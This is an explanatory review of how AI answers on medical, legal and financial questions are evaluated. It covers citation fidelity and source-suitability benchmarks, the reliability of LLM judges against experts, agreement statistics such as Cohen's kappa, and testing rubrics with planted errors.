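*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored support and suitability using CiteTrace, a dataset of 11,200 questions. The questions come from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with 400 from each. The communities include law, medical sciences, personal finance and quantitative finance. In March and April 2026, the researchers put every question to ten models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The prompt didn't specify how many sources to cite or what kind.

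The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations, of which the researchers could retrieve and score 761,495. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, scored them. On 200 examples for each task, its agreement with the majority vote of three people was between 0.80 and 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To score suitability, the judge classifies each cited page by subject and type of publisher. A fixed table then gives a score from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counts as a failure. These are five of its ten rows:

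| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Programming | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Ten experts rated the scores for each subject, and their consensus was always less than two points from the table. The table is a good starting point for a rubric because it scores sources by subject, and a forum can be the best place to look up a programming error but a terrible place to look up a drug interaction.

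But a suitable source needn't be the primary one. A news story about a judgment gets a 3 and passes. An annual report on a company's website also gets only a 3, although it is the primary source for the company's debt. Approved product information on a drug maker's website would probably get a 2 and fail. The table also has no column for date or jurisdiction, so a statute could get a 5 even if it has been repealed or is from the wrong country.

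Another weakness is that the judge scores a citation using the subject of the cited page rather than the subject of the question. If an answer to a medical question cites a blog that the judge classifies as everyday life, the citation gets a 4.

For fidelity, the judge compares the citing text with the page and chooses one of five levels:

| Level | Relationship between the claim and the source | Share of citations |
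|---|---|---|
| 5, supported | The source contains the claim | 61.2% |
| 4, amplified | The source contains a weaker or narrower claim | 7.1% |
| 3, contradicted | The source concludes the opposite | 1.1% |
| 2, misattributed | The source has related content, but in a different context | 6.1% |
| 1, fabricated | The source doesn't contain the claim | 24.5% |

Seo and colleagues count only levels 1 and 2 as unfaithful, which gives a failure rate of 30.6%. They don't count levels 3 and 4 as failures because the source at least contains some form of the claim. That is an odd choice for professional advice, where citing a guideline for the opposite of what it recommends is one of the worst citation errors. Exaggerated claims, such as "may reduce pain" turned into "reduces pain", matter too. Counting every level below 5 as a failure would raise the rate to 38.8%.

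A citation can also be scored as "fabricated" when the claim it supports is true. GPT-5 cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the claim that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a survival rate of about 99.4%. The judge gave the citation a 1 because the percentage and GPT-5's comment on it weren't on the page. A financial rubric with the same rule would fail a correct debt ratio calculated from a company's accounts. It would be better to accept a calculation if the answer shows the figures it used.

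### Two separate faults

Of the citations, 30.6% were unfaithful and 27.1% came from unsuitable sources. The two faults are largely independent. The published breakdown implies that about 6.6% of citations had both, compared with about 8.3% if the faults were completely independent, so checking for one fault does not reliably catch the other. Only about half of the citations had neither fault.

A citation can be faithful to its source but unsuitable, as in one answer from Claude Haiku 4.5. Someone asked why they should avoid exercise after giving blood, and the model accurately repeated a warning from a fitness app's blog. The citation scored 5 for fidelity and 1 for suitability.

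Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other:

| Model | Unfaithful | Unsuitable | From official bodies | From blogs or social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% |
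| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% |

Comparing Perplexity's two models suggests that choosing a source and describing it are different skills. The ordinary model had an unfaithful rate of 34.1%, nearly twice that of the reasoning model, but their unsuitable rates were within two points of each other.

I would be cautious about Claude's low unfaithful rate. For most of the other companies' models, the researchers took the last two sentences before the citation marker. For Claude, they used the "cited_text" field that Anthropic's system returns with each citation. This field appears to hold text from the source, and in the blood donation example it matches the blog almost word for word. If so, the judge was often comparing the source with itself, and Claude's lead may not be real, though the trade-off still appears among the other eight models.

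Another problem is that the researchers couldn't retrieve 36.8% of the citations. Forums and question-and-answer sites were the hardest to retrieve, with 67.9% of addresses missing, so Seo and colleagues describe the failure rates they report as conservative lower bounds. But about a quarter of the missing pages were PDFs and other office documents, which are often research papers or official reports. Leaving those out inflates the unsuitable rate, so the true rate could be above or below 27.1%. This matters most in law and finance, where many judgments and annual reports are PDFs.

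The researchers also cut off each page after 50,000 characters. An annual report can be many times longer, so a judge could mark a correct debt figure as fabricated if the relevant note came after the cutoff. The cutoff may also explain part of the trade-off, since official documents tend to be long.

Citations to medical, legal and financial pages were unsuitable 38.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% for other subjects. Some of that gap comes from the scoring table, which fails every medical blog and passes every blog about everyday life, so the gap doesn't prove that models choose sources less carefully when the stakes are high.

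### Scoring the source on its own

Some evaluators rate cited pages without checking whether they support the claims. For *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,996 pages that 12 AI and search systems returned for 100 questions. A language model gave each page eight scores from 1 to 5. Three scores cover the content's relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five cover the page's freshness, the author's accountability, the owner's accountability, the site's reputation and the clarity of the layout.

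Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5 the best overall score, 89 out of 100. That fits with CiteTrace, where GPT-5 had the fewest unsuitable sources. But CiteTrace found that 42.3% of GPT-5's citations were unfaithful, which Jin and colleagues couldn't detect because they rated pages, not claims.

The overall score also handles outdated law badly. It weights each content score 1.5 times as much as each other score. Suppose a repealed statute on a government website gets a 1 for freshness and a 5 for everything else. Its total is (1.5 × 15 + 21) ÷ 47.5, or 92 out of 100, which is above GPT-5's average. For professional questions, an out-of-date source should fail even if it scores well on things like layout.

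The judge was also least accurate on freshness. Two graduate students marked 45 pages by hand, and the judge's freshness scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.91 points, compared with 0.37 to 0.56 for the other seven scores. The examples in the judge's prompt came from the same 45 pages, so its error on new pages could be larger. Freshness is hard to score partly because a recent update doesn't make a source current. A blog post from last week may describe a rule that Parliament has repealed, while England's Law of Property Act 1925 is still in force.

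*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method for AI answers about news and politics. Its judge classifies each source as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It also flags outlets whose editorial decisions a government controls. An expert panel's formula turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole answer.

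Sorting sources into types is easier to do consistently than rating their authority from 1 to 5. Agreement on source type was 0.83 between two experts who hadn't helped write the standards. The judge's F1 score against the experts' final labels was 0.81. F1 falls when a judge applies a label wrongly or misses one.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to build their own source-quality judges without expert guidance. Agreement with experts on which sources were bad was 0.79 for the expert-guided judge, and 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' judges. The comparison was rather unfair, because the experts' definition of "bad" included categories that nobody had told the agents about, such as commercial and informal content. Still, the result shows that "rate the quality of this source" is too vague an instruction, even for a capable model.

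Even the expert-guided judge did much worse on whole answers, where its rank correlation with the experts' overall sourcing scores was 0.37. The test also covered only news topics, so a medical, legal or financial version would need new categories. For example, a legal version would have to separate statutes and judgments from government press releases.

### LLM judges as citation checkers

An LLM judge can reliably check whether sources support claims only if it can tell good citations from bad ones. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on one long report covering 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping. The researchers altered about 60% of the report's claims, using 19 methods such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect, or linking to a page on the wrong subject. The judges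 marked 624 pairs of claims and citations, once for relevance and once for support.

One altered claim describes the Taylor series from calculus as a finite sum but links to a textbook chapter that defines it as an infinite one. The chapter covers the Taylor series but contradicts the claim, so the correct marks are "relevant" and "not supported".

The judges often confused the two because the relevance prompt included an instruction to consider whether the page provides "supporting information for the claims". A judge following this instruction would reject the textbook chapter twice for the same fault. Leung and colleagues say this overlap was the most common source of disagreement about relevance. By the reference labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant, but the judges accepted only 42.9% to 72.0%.

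A better relevance question would be "Does the page discuss the subject of the claim, whether or not it agrees with the claim?" An evaluator who only wants a score could leave out relevance, since a page that supports a claim is nearly always relevant. Relevance is more useful for diagnosing errors. If the page is irrelevant, the model picked the wrong document, but if it is relevant and doesn't support the claim, the model probably misread the page or exaggerated what it says.

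When assessing support, the judges were good at catching altered claims. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest changes and nearly all the simple negations. Their main mistake was rejecting good citations, which they did 18% to 47% of the time, depending on the judge. This can badly distort a benchmark. If 70 of 100 citations support their claims, the strictest judge would accept only 37 and the most lenient about 57, even if both caught every bad citation.

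More expensive judge models were not reliably better. The most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences between judges on support were within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest, did best on relevance.

These results come from one deliberately difficult document, in which only 18.4% of citations supported their claims, so the judges' error rates may be quite different on ordinary answers. The reference labels also started from the votes of six language models, two of which were among the eight judges tested, although a person reviewed every label. Before using a judge on legal or medical answers, an evaluator should test it on citations from that field, including some known to be good and some known to be bad.

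### Audits of medical and financial answers

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit of five chatbots in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, they asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for a total of 250 answers. They also asked the chatbots for scientific references and scored those separately from the advice.

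BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that about half the chatbots' answers were problematic and that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references. The median score for completeness of the references was 40%. Completeness is a limited measure because an invented reference can include an author, title, journal and year, while a reference to a real paper may lack its date. An evaluator still has to look up each paper to check whether it exists, and read it to check whether it supports the advice.

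The results are also a poor guide to current chatbots. The researchers ran the test in February 2025, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022. The questions were designed to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so even then, fewer than half of their answers to everyday questions may have been problematic.

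BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) reports that chatbots can typically draw only on papers that are free to read, which make up 30–50% of published studies. Paywalls may also block an automated checker. If it can't open a trial report, it should record "could not check" and leave the decision to someone with access.

Doctors also have older checklists for health information. In *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, Luo, Cao and Ding (2026) had two urologists rate 60 chatbot answers with several of these, including the JAMA benchmarks. Raters use the benchmarks to check whether a web page shows its author, sources, date and ownership. This is quick, but it only tests whether the information is present, so a neatly presented invented reference could pass.

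In finance, no regulator or consumer body (such as the UK's Which?) appears to have published an audit that scores AI answers on their sources in this way. The limited evidence comes mostly from CiteTrace and from Ahuja's traceability scale for investment banking. One CiteTrace question was about the upper and lower bounds on the price of VIX futures, which are contracts on expected stock market volatility. Ten of the 13 citations from Anthropic's models led to official or research sources, while all three from Perplexity's led to blogs. One question isn't enough to judge which company's models are better for finance, but it shows how much the sources for the same question can differ.

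### The right document without a link

Automated checks often start from links, so they may treat an answer that names the right document without linking to it as unsourced. For example, "See section 213 of the Housing Act 2004" is a good legal citation, and a lawyer could find the text in seconds, but it has no link. A link to the homepage of a government website would count as a source, though it is much less useful.

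A link can lead to the wrong document, or be broken even though the document exists. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found that four chatbots cited only real sources, but some of their links were broken or irrelevant. In CiteTrace, GPT-5 cited a real and authoritative source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, but linked to a website that had shut down months earlier.

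A rubric can score the document, the place in the document and the link separately. For a question about a company's debt, it might award 3 points for naming the 2025 annual report, 2 for giving the note or page, and 1 for a working link. An answer with the right report and note but no link would get 5 out of 6. An answer with only a link to the company's homepage would get 0, because the homepage doesn't contain the figure.

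The name of a source has to be specific enough to identify one document. "According to NICE guidelines" is too vague, because the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has published hundreds of guidelines. A fair test is whether a reader with no professional training could find the right passage with one search. A link to the source should count for more in an app for patients than in a tool for lawyers, who have legal databases and know how to use them.

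### When a citation earns undeserved trust

A bad citation can be worse than none. Ding and colleagues (2025), cited by Jin and colleagues, found that citations increase people's trust in an answer even if they don't check the sources carefully. Readers often can't tell from an answer's text that its citations are bad. The ten models in CiteTrace all reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but their shares of unfaithful citations ranged from 0% to 100%.

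A rubric that rewards every citation will reward some that make an answer seem more trustworthy than it is. A points scheme can avoid this by treating a false attribution as worse than a missing citation, as Magesh and colleagues did. For example, a primary source that supports the claim could earn 2 points, any other supporting source 1 point and a missing citation 0, while an invented source or one that doesn't support the claim could lose 2.

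The deposit answer would then score 2 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −1. If the model removed the two bad citations but kept the claims, the score would rise to 3. The share of claims with a citation would fall from 4/4 to 2/4, even though the tenant would no longer be relying on an invented case and a judgment that decided the opposite.

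## Choosing graders and measuring their agreement

Graders using the same rubric can give the same answer different scores. The deposit answer scores −1 only if the grader spots both its invented case and its misused judgment. A housing lawyer may spot both from memory, while a lay grader would have to look up the two cases and might misread the judgment. A language model could check both citations in seconds, or it could accept them because they look right.

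### Experts, lay graders and LLM judges

Experts are the best graders for points that neither the rubric nor a document settles, such as whether the evidence justified telling a client "you would probably win". Their time usually costs more than other people's, though prices vary. In *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 649 open-ended questions on Chinese law, three legal experts scored answers to 50 questions for about $221 in total, or roughly $1.50 per question for each expert.

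Lay graders can compare an answer with a fact the rubric supplies. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, tested lay graders on two tasks. Three administrative assistants marked school essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology marked answers to specialised biology questions. GPT-4.1, now an old model, used the same rubrics.

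The lay graders' essay marks differed from the experts' by an average of 16% of the scale, and GPT-4.1's differed by 3 percentage points less. On biology, GPT-4.1 was 1.5 points closer to the experts than the lay graders were, but that difference could be due to chance. Each lay grader took about five hours to mark 47 essays, at a cost of $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents. The pilot is weak evidence about accuracy because it had only six lay graders and no medical, legal or financial answers, but the difference in cost is too large to be due to chance.

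| Grader | Cost in these studies | Knowledge | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | About $1.50 per question | Deep, within one field | Fills gaps in the question with personal assumptions; reads borderline criteria differently from colleagues |
| Lay grader | $5 to $6 per answer | Mostly what the rubric supplies | Misses technical errors; misreads instructions |
| LLM judge | Less than half a cent per answer | Broad, but sometimes wrong or out of date | Accepts near misses; marks down hedges; changes its marks when the prompt changes |

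The lay graders cost more than the lawyers because RAND paid its own staff $60 an hour. At the usual rates on a crowdwork site, lay graders would have cost $1.30 to $1.70 per answer.

Lay graders are the natural choice for rating how confident an answer sounds, because most people who ask about a rash or a pension are laypeople too. Experts could then rate whether the evidence justifies that confidence, and an LLM judge could grade the thousands of answers that people don't have time to read.

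### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of answers that two graders mark the same way. Suppose two graders check 200 answers for invented citations. Each marks 20 as faulty, but only 10 answers are in both sets.

| | Grader B: faulty | Grader B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: faulty | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Grader A: sound | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The graders agree on 10 + 170 = 180 answers, so their raw agreement is 90%. But they agree on only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them marked as faulty.

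Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both graders had picked their 20 faulty answers at random, they would both call an answer faulty 10% × 10% = 1% of the time and both call it sound 90% × 90% = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

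When faults are rare, raw agreement can be high by chance. If grader A marked 20 of 200 answers as faulty, someone who marked all 200 as sound without reading them would agree with grader A 90% of the time, but their kappa would be 0. The same raw agreement is more impressive when faults are common. If two graders each marked 100 of the 200 answers as faulty, and 90 of those answers were the same, their raw agreement would also be 90%, but their kappa would be 0.80.

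Kappa can fall when a fault is rare, even if the graders are just as accurate. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of faulty answers, wrongly flag 5% of sound ones and make their mistakes independently. If half the answers are faulty, their raw agreement is 86% and their kappa is 0.72. If one answer in 20 is faulty, raw agreement rises to 90% but kappa falls to 0.41. Comparing kappas from two benchmarks is therefore risky without knowing how common the fault was in each.

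Neither measure shows whether either grader is right. Two graders who both wrongly believe that adults can take 6 g of paracetamol a day will agree perfectly about the paracetamol answer.

### How far experts agree

HealthBench's grader study tested expert agreement by having 186 physicians mark whether answers met given criteria. They gave 60,896 marks of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion. The study used the 34 shared criteria that physicians had agreed on, not the thousands written for specific questions.

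*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (February 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all marks were "met", two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. If every case had two graders, as 94% did, kappa would be only about 0.36.

Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of their disagreement. They accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the marks of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. They disagreed most about whether an answer sought the right context (30.0% of cases) and least about hedging (19.2%).

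For some of the questions, physicians had separately agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty involved. The labels made it possible to compare disagreement across kinds of question:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, relative to none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

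Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. In a separate comparison, missing context alone multiplied the odds by 1.56, so it may not explain the full 2.55.

The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty makes sense. If medicine has no firm answer, physicians can still agree that the model should admit it. But if someone with a swollen calf doesn't mention whether they have had a clot before, one physician may assume they have and another that they haven't. The two will then disagree about whether "see a doctor this week" is good advice. An evaluator can fix this by adding the missing fact to the question or by writing a criterion that rewards asking about it.

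Better questions would remove only part of the disagreement, because these labels explained about 3% of the variation in it. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which the analysis couldn't measure because no physician graded the same case twice. The analysis cites a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline condition, and repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time.

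A single expert's mark is an informed opinion, so an LLM judge that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. Three experts are much more useful than two, because a disagreement between two shows only that the case is hard. If each expert is right 85% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three is right 94% of the time. In practice the gain will be smaller, since experts trained in the same way may make the same mistakes.

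When a document settles a question, evaluators should follow it over the experts, since 28 criteria in HealthBench Professional contradict guidelines. Expert marks are most valuable on questions of judgment. For those questions, evaluators should record how the experts split, because a judge that agrees with one expert out of three makes a different kind of error from one that contradicts all three.

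### How LLM judges compare with experts

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marks with those of HealthBench's physicians using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the rarer mark counts as much as the common one. A judge that marked everything as "met" would be correct about 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When physicians' marks were tested instead, macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

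Disagreement among physicians probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4.1's modest score, although *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* attributes the score mainly to it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five newer judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a sample of HealthBench cases that excluded physician ties. The judges' majority verdict still had a macro F1 of only 0.681. With HealthBench's official grading prompt, the same judges scored 0.619. The samples and prompts differ too much to rank these judges against GPT-4.1, but agreement with physicians clearly remains a problem for newer models.

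In law, Chen and colleagues compared the marks of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, with those of the three legal experts. On average, the model agreed with an expert on 79.36% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. This is better agreement than the 90% in the invented example, because "met" and "not met" were about equally common here, so chance agreement was only about 50%.

The legal kappa is also higher than the rough figure of 0.36 between physicians, but the two aren't directly comparable. LexRubric's criteria are specific to each question and often name the rule that the answer must state, whereas HealthBench's 34 shared criteria require more judgment from the grader.

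Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, tested judges on 3,486 single marks, each for one answer and one criterion. The answers were to general instructions rather than medical or legal questions. The harder part of the test contains only criteria on which four LLM judges had repeatedly disagreed. These are some of the results, as the average of the judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and on those that weren't, so that guessing scores 50%:

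| Judge | Accuracy on disputed criteria |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% |
| o3 | 84.8% |

The o3 figure is biased upward because o3 was one of the two models used to set the reference marks. Those marks are also imperfect, matching people's marks on 85% of a sample of 160. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easier part of the test, so an evaluator who tried it only on easy criteria would have had little warning of how badly it does on hard ones.

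The choice of judge can also change a model's score considerably. Pan and colleagues had three judges mark one model's answers against a whole checklist at once, without giving reasons, and the scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges marked one criterion at a time and gave their reasons first, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. Many published comparisons rank models on differences smaller than this 12-point gap.

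### Can a cheap judge replace an expensive one?

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* makes the best case for cheap judges. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, were each run at three levels of reasoning effort to mark answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores, while differences between the answers accounted for 95.6%. Judges from the most expensive tier gave almost the same marks.

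The study then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. The study's measure of reliability is 1 when judges are interchangeable and 0 when a score depends entirely on which judge gave it.

| What the judge had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, scores also rose by 7% of full marks, and judges that reasoned more stayed closer to the original marks. Judges had to work out the answer themselves instead of comparing responses with the official one, which gives stronger models an advantage. They still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve, but did much worse on questions where the official answer was their only way to check a response.

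Han and Kim tried to improve rubrics by having a language model clarify the clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, this increased agreement among the judges by 0.069 on a scale similar to kappa, but didn't detectably change their agreement with human experts. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement changed detectably, perhaps because the procedure rewrote only five of the 34 criteria.

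Rewording a criterion can make judges agree on the wrong reading. Suppose a criterion for the calf answer is "advises prompt medical attention", and some judges take "prompt" to mean the same day while others take it to mean within a week. If an editor changes it to "within a week", the judges will all agree, but the doctors who wrote the criterion may have meant the same day. Disagreement between judges is a good way to find unclear criteria, but someone still has to ask the experts what they meant.

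Grading several criteria together can also change the marks. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had open-weight models mark HealthBench answers one criterion at a time, then with up to ten criteria in one prompt. Qwen3-32B gave the same mark both times for 88.7% of criteria, but all its marks stayed the same for only 36% of answers. When the models repeated the same task, they gave the same mark at least 98% of the time, so randomness doesn't explain the changes. Changing only the order of the criteria sometimes reversed a mark.

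That experiment measured consistency, but Pan and colleagues found a similar effect on accuracy. GPT-4.1 was right 82.2% of the time when it marked one criterion per prompt and 70.4% when it marked the whole checklist at once. However, Dev and colleagues found no consistent advantage in marking items separately. On the biology answers, separate marking seemed to help smaller models and slightly hurt GPT-4.1, though the differences were within the margin of error.

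These results are compatible because their conditions differ. The most important difference is whether the rubric contains the fact that the judge needs. The criterion "gives the 4 g daily limit" contains it, whereas "gives a safe dose" requires the judge to supply it. Many of the criteria that judges struggled with in RubricEval were vaguer, such as those about overall quality or whether the answer stayed in character.

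The number of criteria also matters. The exam questions had at most four criteria each, so one criterion had little chance to affect another, while HealthBench questions average about ten. Cheap models also vary widely in ability. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are recent models from leading companies, while Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, scored only 65% on the easy half of RubricEval. The exam study doesn't show that a judge of that size would be good enough.

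The studies also measure different things. Dev and colleagues measured errors in the total score, where an overly generous mark can cancel out an overly harsh one. Pan and colleagues counted every wrong mark. An evaluator who only wants to rank models may be able to tolerate errors that cancel out. They are a problem for someone who wants to know how often a model invents citations, because that figure may depend on a single criterion.

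The exam study had no human markers, so its reliability figures measure only how well the judges agreed with one another. The study checked that blank answers earned nothing and official answers earned nearly full marks, but those are the easiest cases to grade. A cheap judge is reasonable for criteria that state the correct fact, but evaluators should compare it with experts before using it to decide whether an answer was too confident or a source was good enough.

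Human marks can also improve the judge's scores directly. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) fixed the rubric's interpretation in advance, made the judge cite evidence from the text and adjusted its scores using 200 human-marked examples. On school essays, a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily rose from 0.44 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.68 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These results suggest that a few hundred human marks can matter more than the size of the judge, though the method worked less well with Llama judges on summaries.

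### Checking a judge before using it

An evaluator can check a judge in five steps:

1. Have three experts independently mark a sample of answers from the same field, with the relevant documents in front of them.
2. Have the judge mark the same answers, one criterion per prompt, giving its reasons before each mark.
3. Calculate the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate for each criterion.
4. Run the judge several times and count how many marks change.
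5. Use a judge from a different model family than the model under test.

The miss rate is the share of real faults that the judge fails to mark, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it marks as faulty. Suppose grader A in the table of 200 answers is the expert panel and grader B is the judge. The judge misses 10 of the 20 faulty answers (50%) and marks 10 of the 180 sound ones as faulty (5.6%). These rates are more informative than "90% agreement" because they show that the judge would miss half the invented citations.

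Rates for each criterion also show which criteria need attention. For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers for which the correct marks were certain and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. The judge got 4.7% of marks wrong, almost always by being too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers, often because a sentence on a similar subject stood in their place, and rejected 0.1% of the points that were present. Five of the 130 criteria produced 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five or having a person grade them could remove a large share of the errors.

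An evaluator can't get this information from the judge's marks alone. Zhu calculated a common measure of internal consistency and got 0.522 from the judge's marks and 0.523 from the correct ones. The measure described the set of answers but didn't show the judge's errors. The test also produced no usable marks for 30 of the 210 answers, including every answer to two of the questions. Evaluators should report such gaps, since excluding unmarked answers can remove the hardest questions from the result.

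Measuring how often a judge misses a rare fault takes a larger sample. If one answer in 20 has an invented citation, 200 answers will contain about ten. A judge that misses two of those ten has a measured miss rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Adding answers that are likely to contain the fault helps, as long as the evaluator doesn't use the judge to find them, because a sample of faults the judge has already noticed would make its miss rate look far too low.

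Pan and colleagues found that asking a judge for its reasons raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points when it took one criterion at a time. The reasons are also worth reading, because the mark can contradict them. One HealthBench criterion that Han and Kim tested is met only if the answer does *not* ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer had asked such questions and so failed the criterion, but then recorded it as "met". A short script or a second model can look for such contradictions.

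Running the judge more than once shows how much of a result is noise. On HealthBench, Han and Kim found that GPT-6 Luna's marks differed between two runs in 8.6% of comparisons, while Claude Haiku 4.5's never did. A consistent judge can still be wrong, as Haiku's reversed mark shows, so repeat runs can't replace the expert sample. If the judge has to mark several criteria at once to save money, the evaluator should also shuffle the order of the criteria between runs.

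The evidence for choosing a judge from a different model family is thinner. Ahuja suspected that judges favoured their own family, but the exam study found no sign of it. Models from one family may still miss the same errors. In Han and Kim's tests, three Claude judges agreed with one another more than three small judges from different companies did (average kappa of 0.71 against 0.58 on news summaries), although differences in model size may explain some of the gap. If the judge and the model under test have both learned an incorrect daily limit of 6 g for paracetamol, the judge will pass the error unless the rubric gives the correct limit. Using a judge from a different family takes little extra effort and matters most for criteria that rely on the judge's own knowledge.

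## Testing a rubric with planted errors

Even a grader who applies every criterion correctly can't deduct points for an error that no criterion covers. Comparing the grader with experts won't reveal the gap, because the experts mark the same criteria. A more direct test is to plant a known error in an answer and see whether the score falls:

1. Take an answer to one of the benchmark's questions.
2. Copy it and plant one error in the copy, leaving the rest unchanged.
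3. Have the same grader score both versions separately with the same rubric.
4. Repeat this with many answers, and count how often the score falls, stays the same or rises.

The calf rubric would fail this test, because adding the invented journal left the answer's score unchanged.

The paired AUROC turns the three counts into one number. It gives full credit for a fall, half credit for a tie and none for a rise:

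paired AUROC = share of falls + (share of ties ÷ 2)

A rubric that always gives the altered answer a lower score gets 1, and scoring at random gives 0.5 on average. A rubric can get 0.5 because planted errors never change its scores, or because they raise scores as often as they lower them. Evaluators should therefore also report the shares of altered answers that scored lower than, the same as and higher than the originals.

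### Planting errors in medical answers

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from real medical cases posted online. They compiled 13 types of error from earlier research on medical AI and revised the list with clinicians. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, wrote the original answers.

Two language models independently judged which types of error would fit each answer, and a type was used only if both agreed that it fit. A third model then planted the error without access to the rubric, so it could not target or avoid particular criteria. If an answer stated the same fact twice, the model had to change it in both places. In one example from its instructions, a course of blood thinners is cut from three months to three weeks, and the review at three months is also moved to three weeks.

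A program checked that each edit was small. For example, a dosage error could replace only about six words or parts of words, and an invented study could add up to two sentences. Another language model checked that the error was of the right type, could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. The model that planted the error could revise a rejected edit once.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. They saw the changed text highlighted and had to say whether it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs (69.2%).

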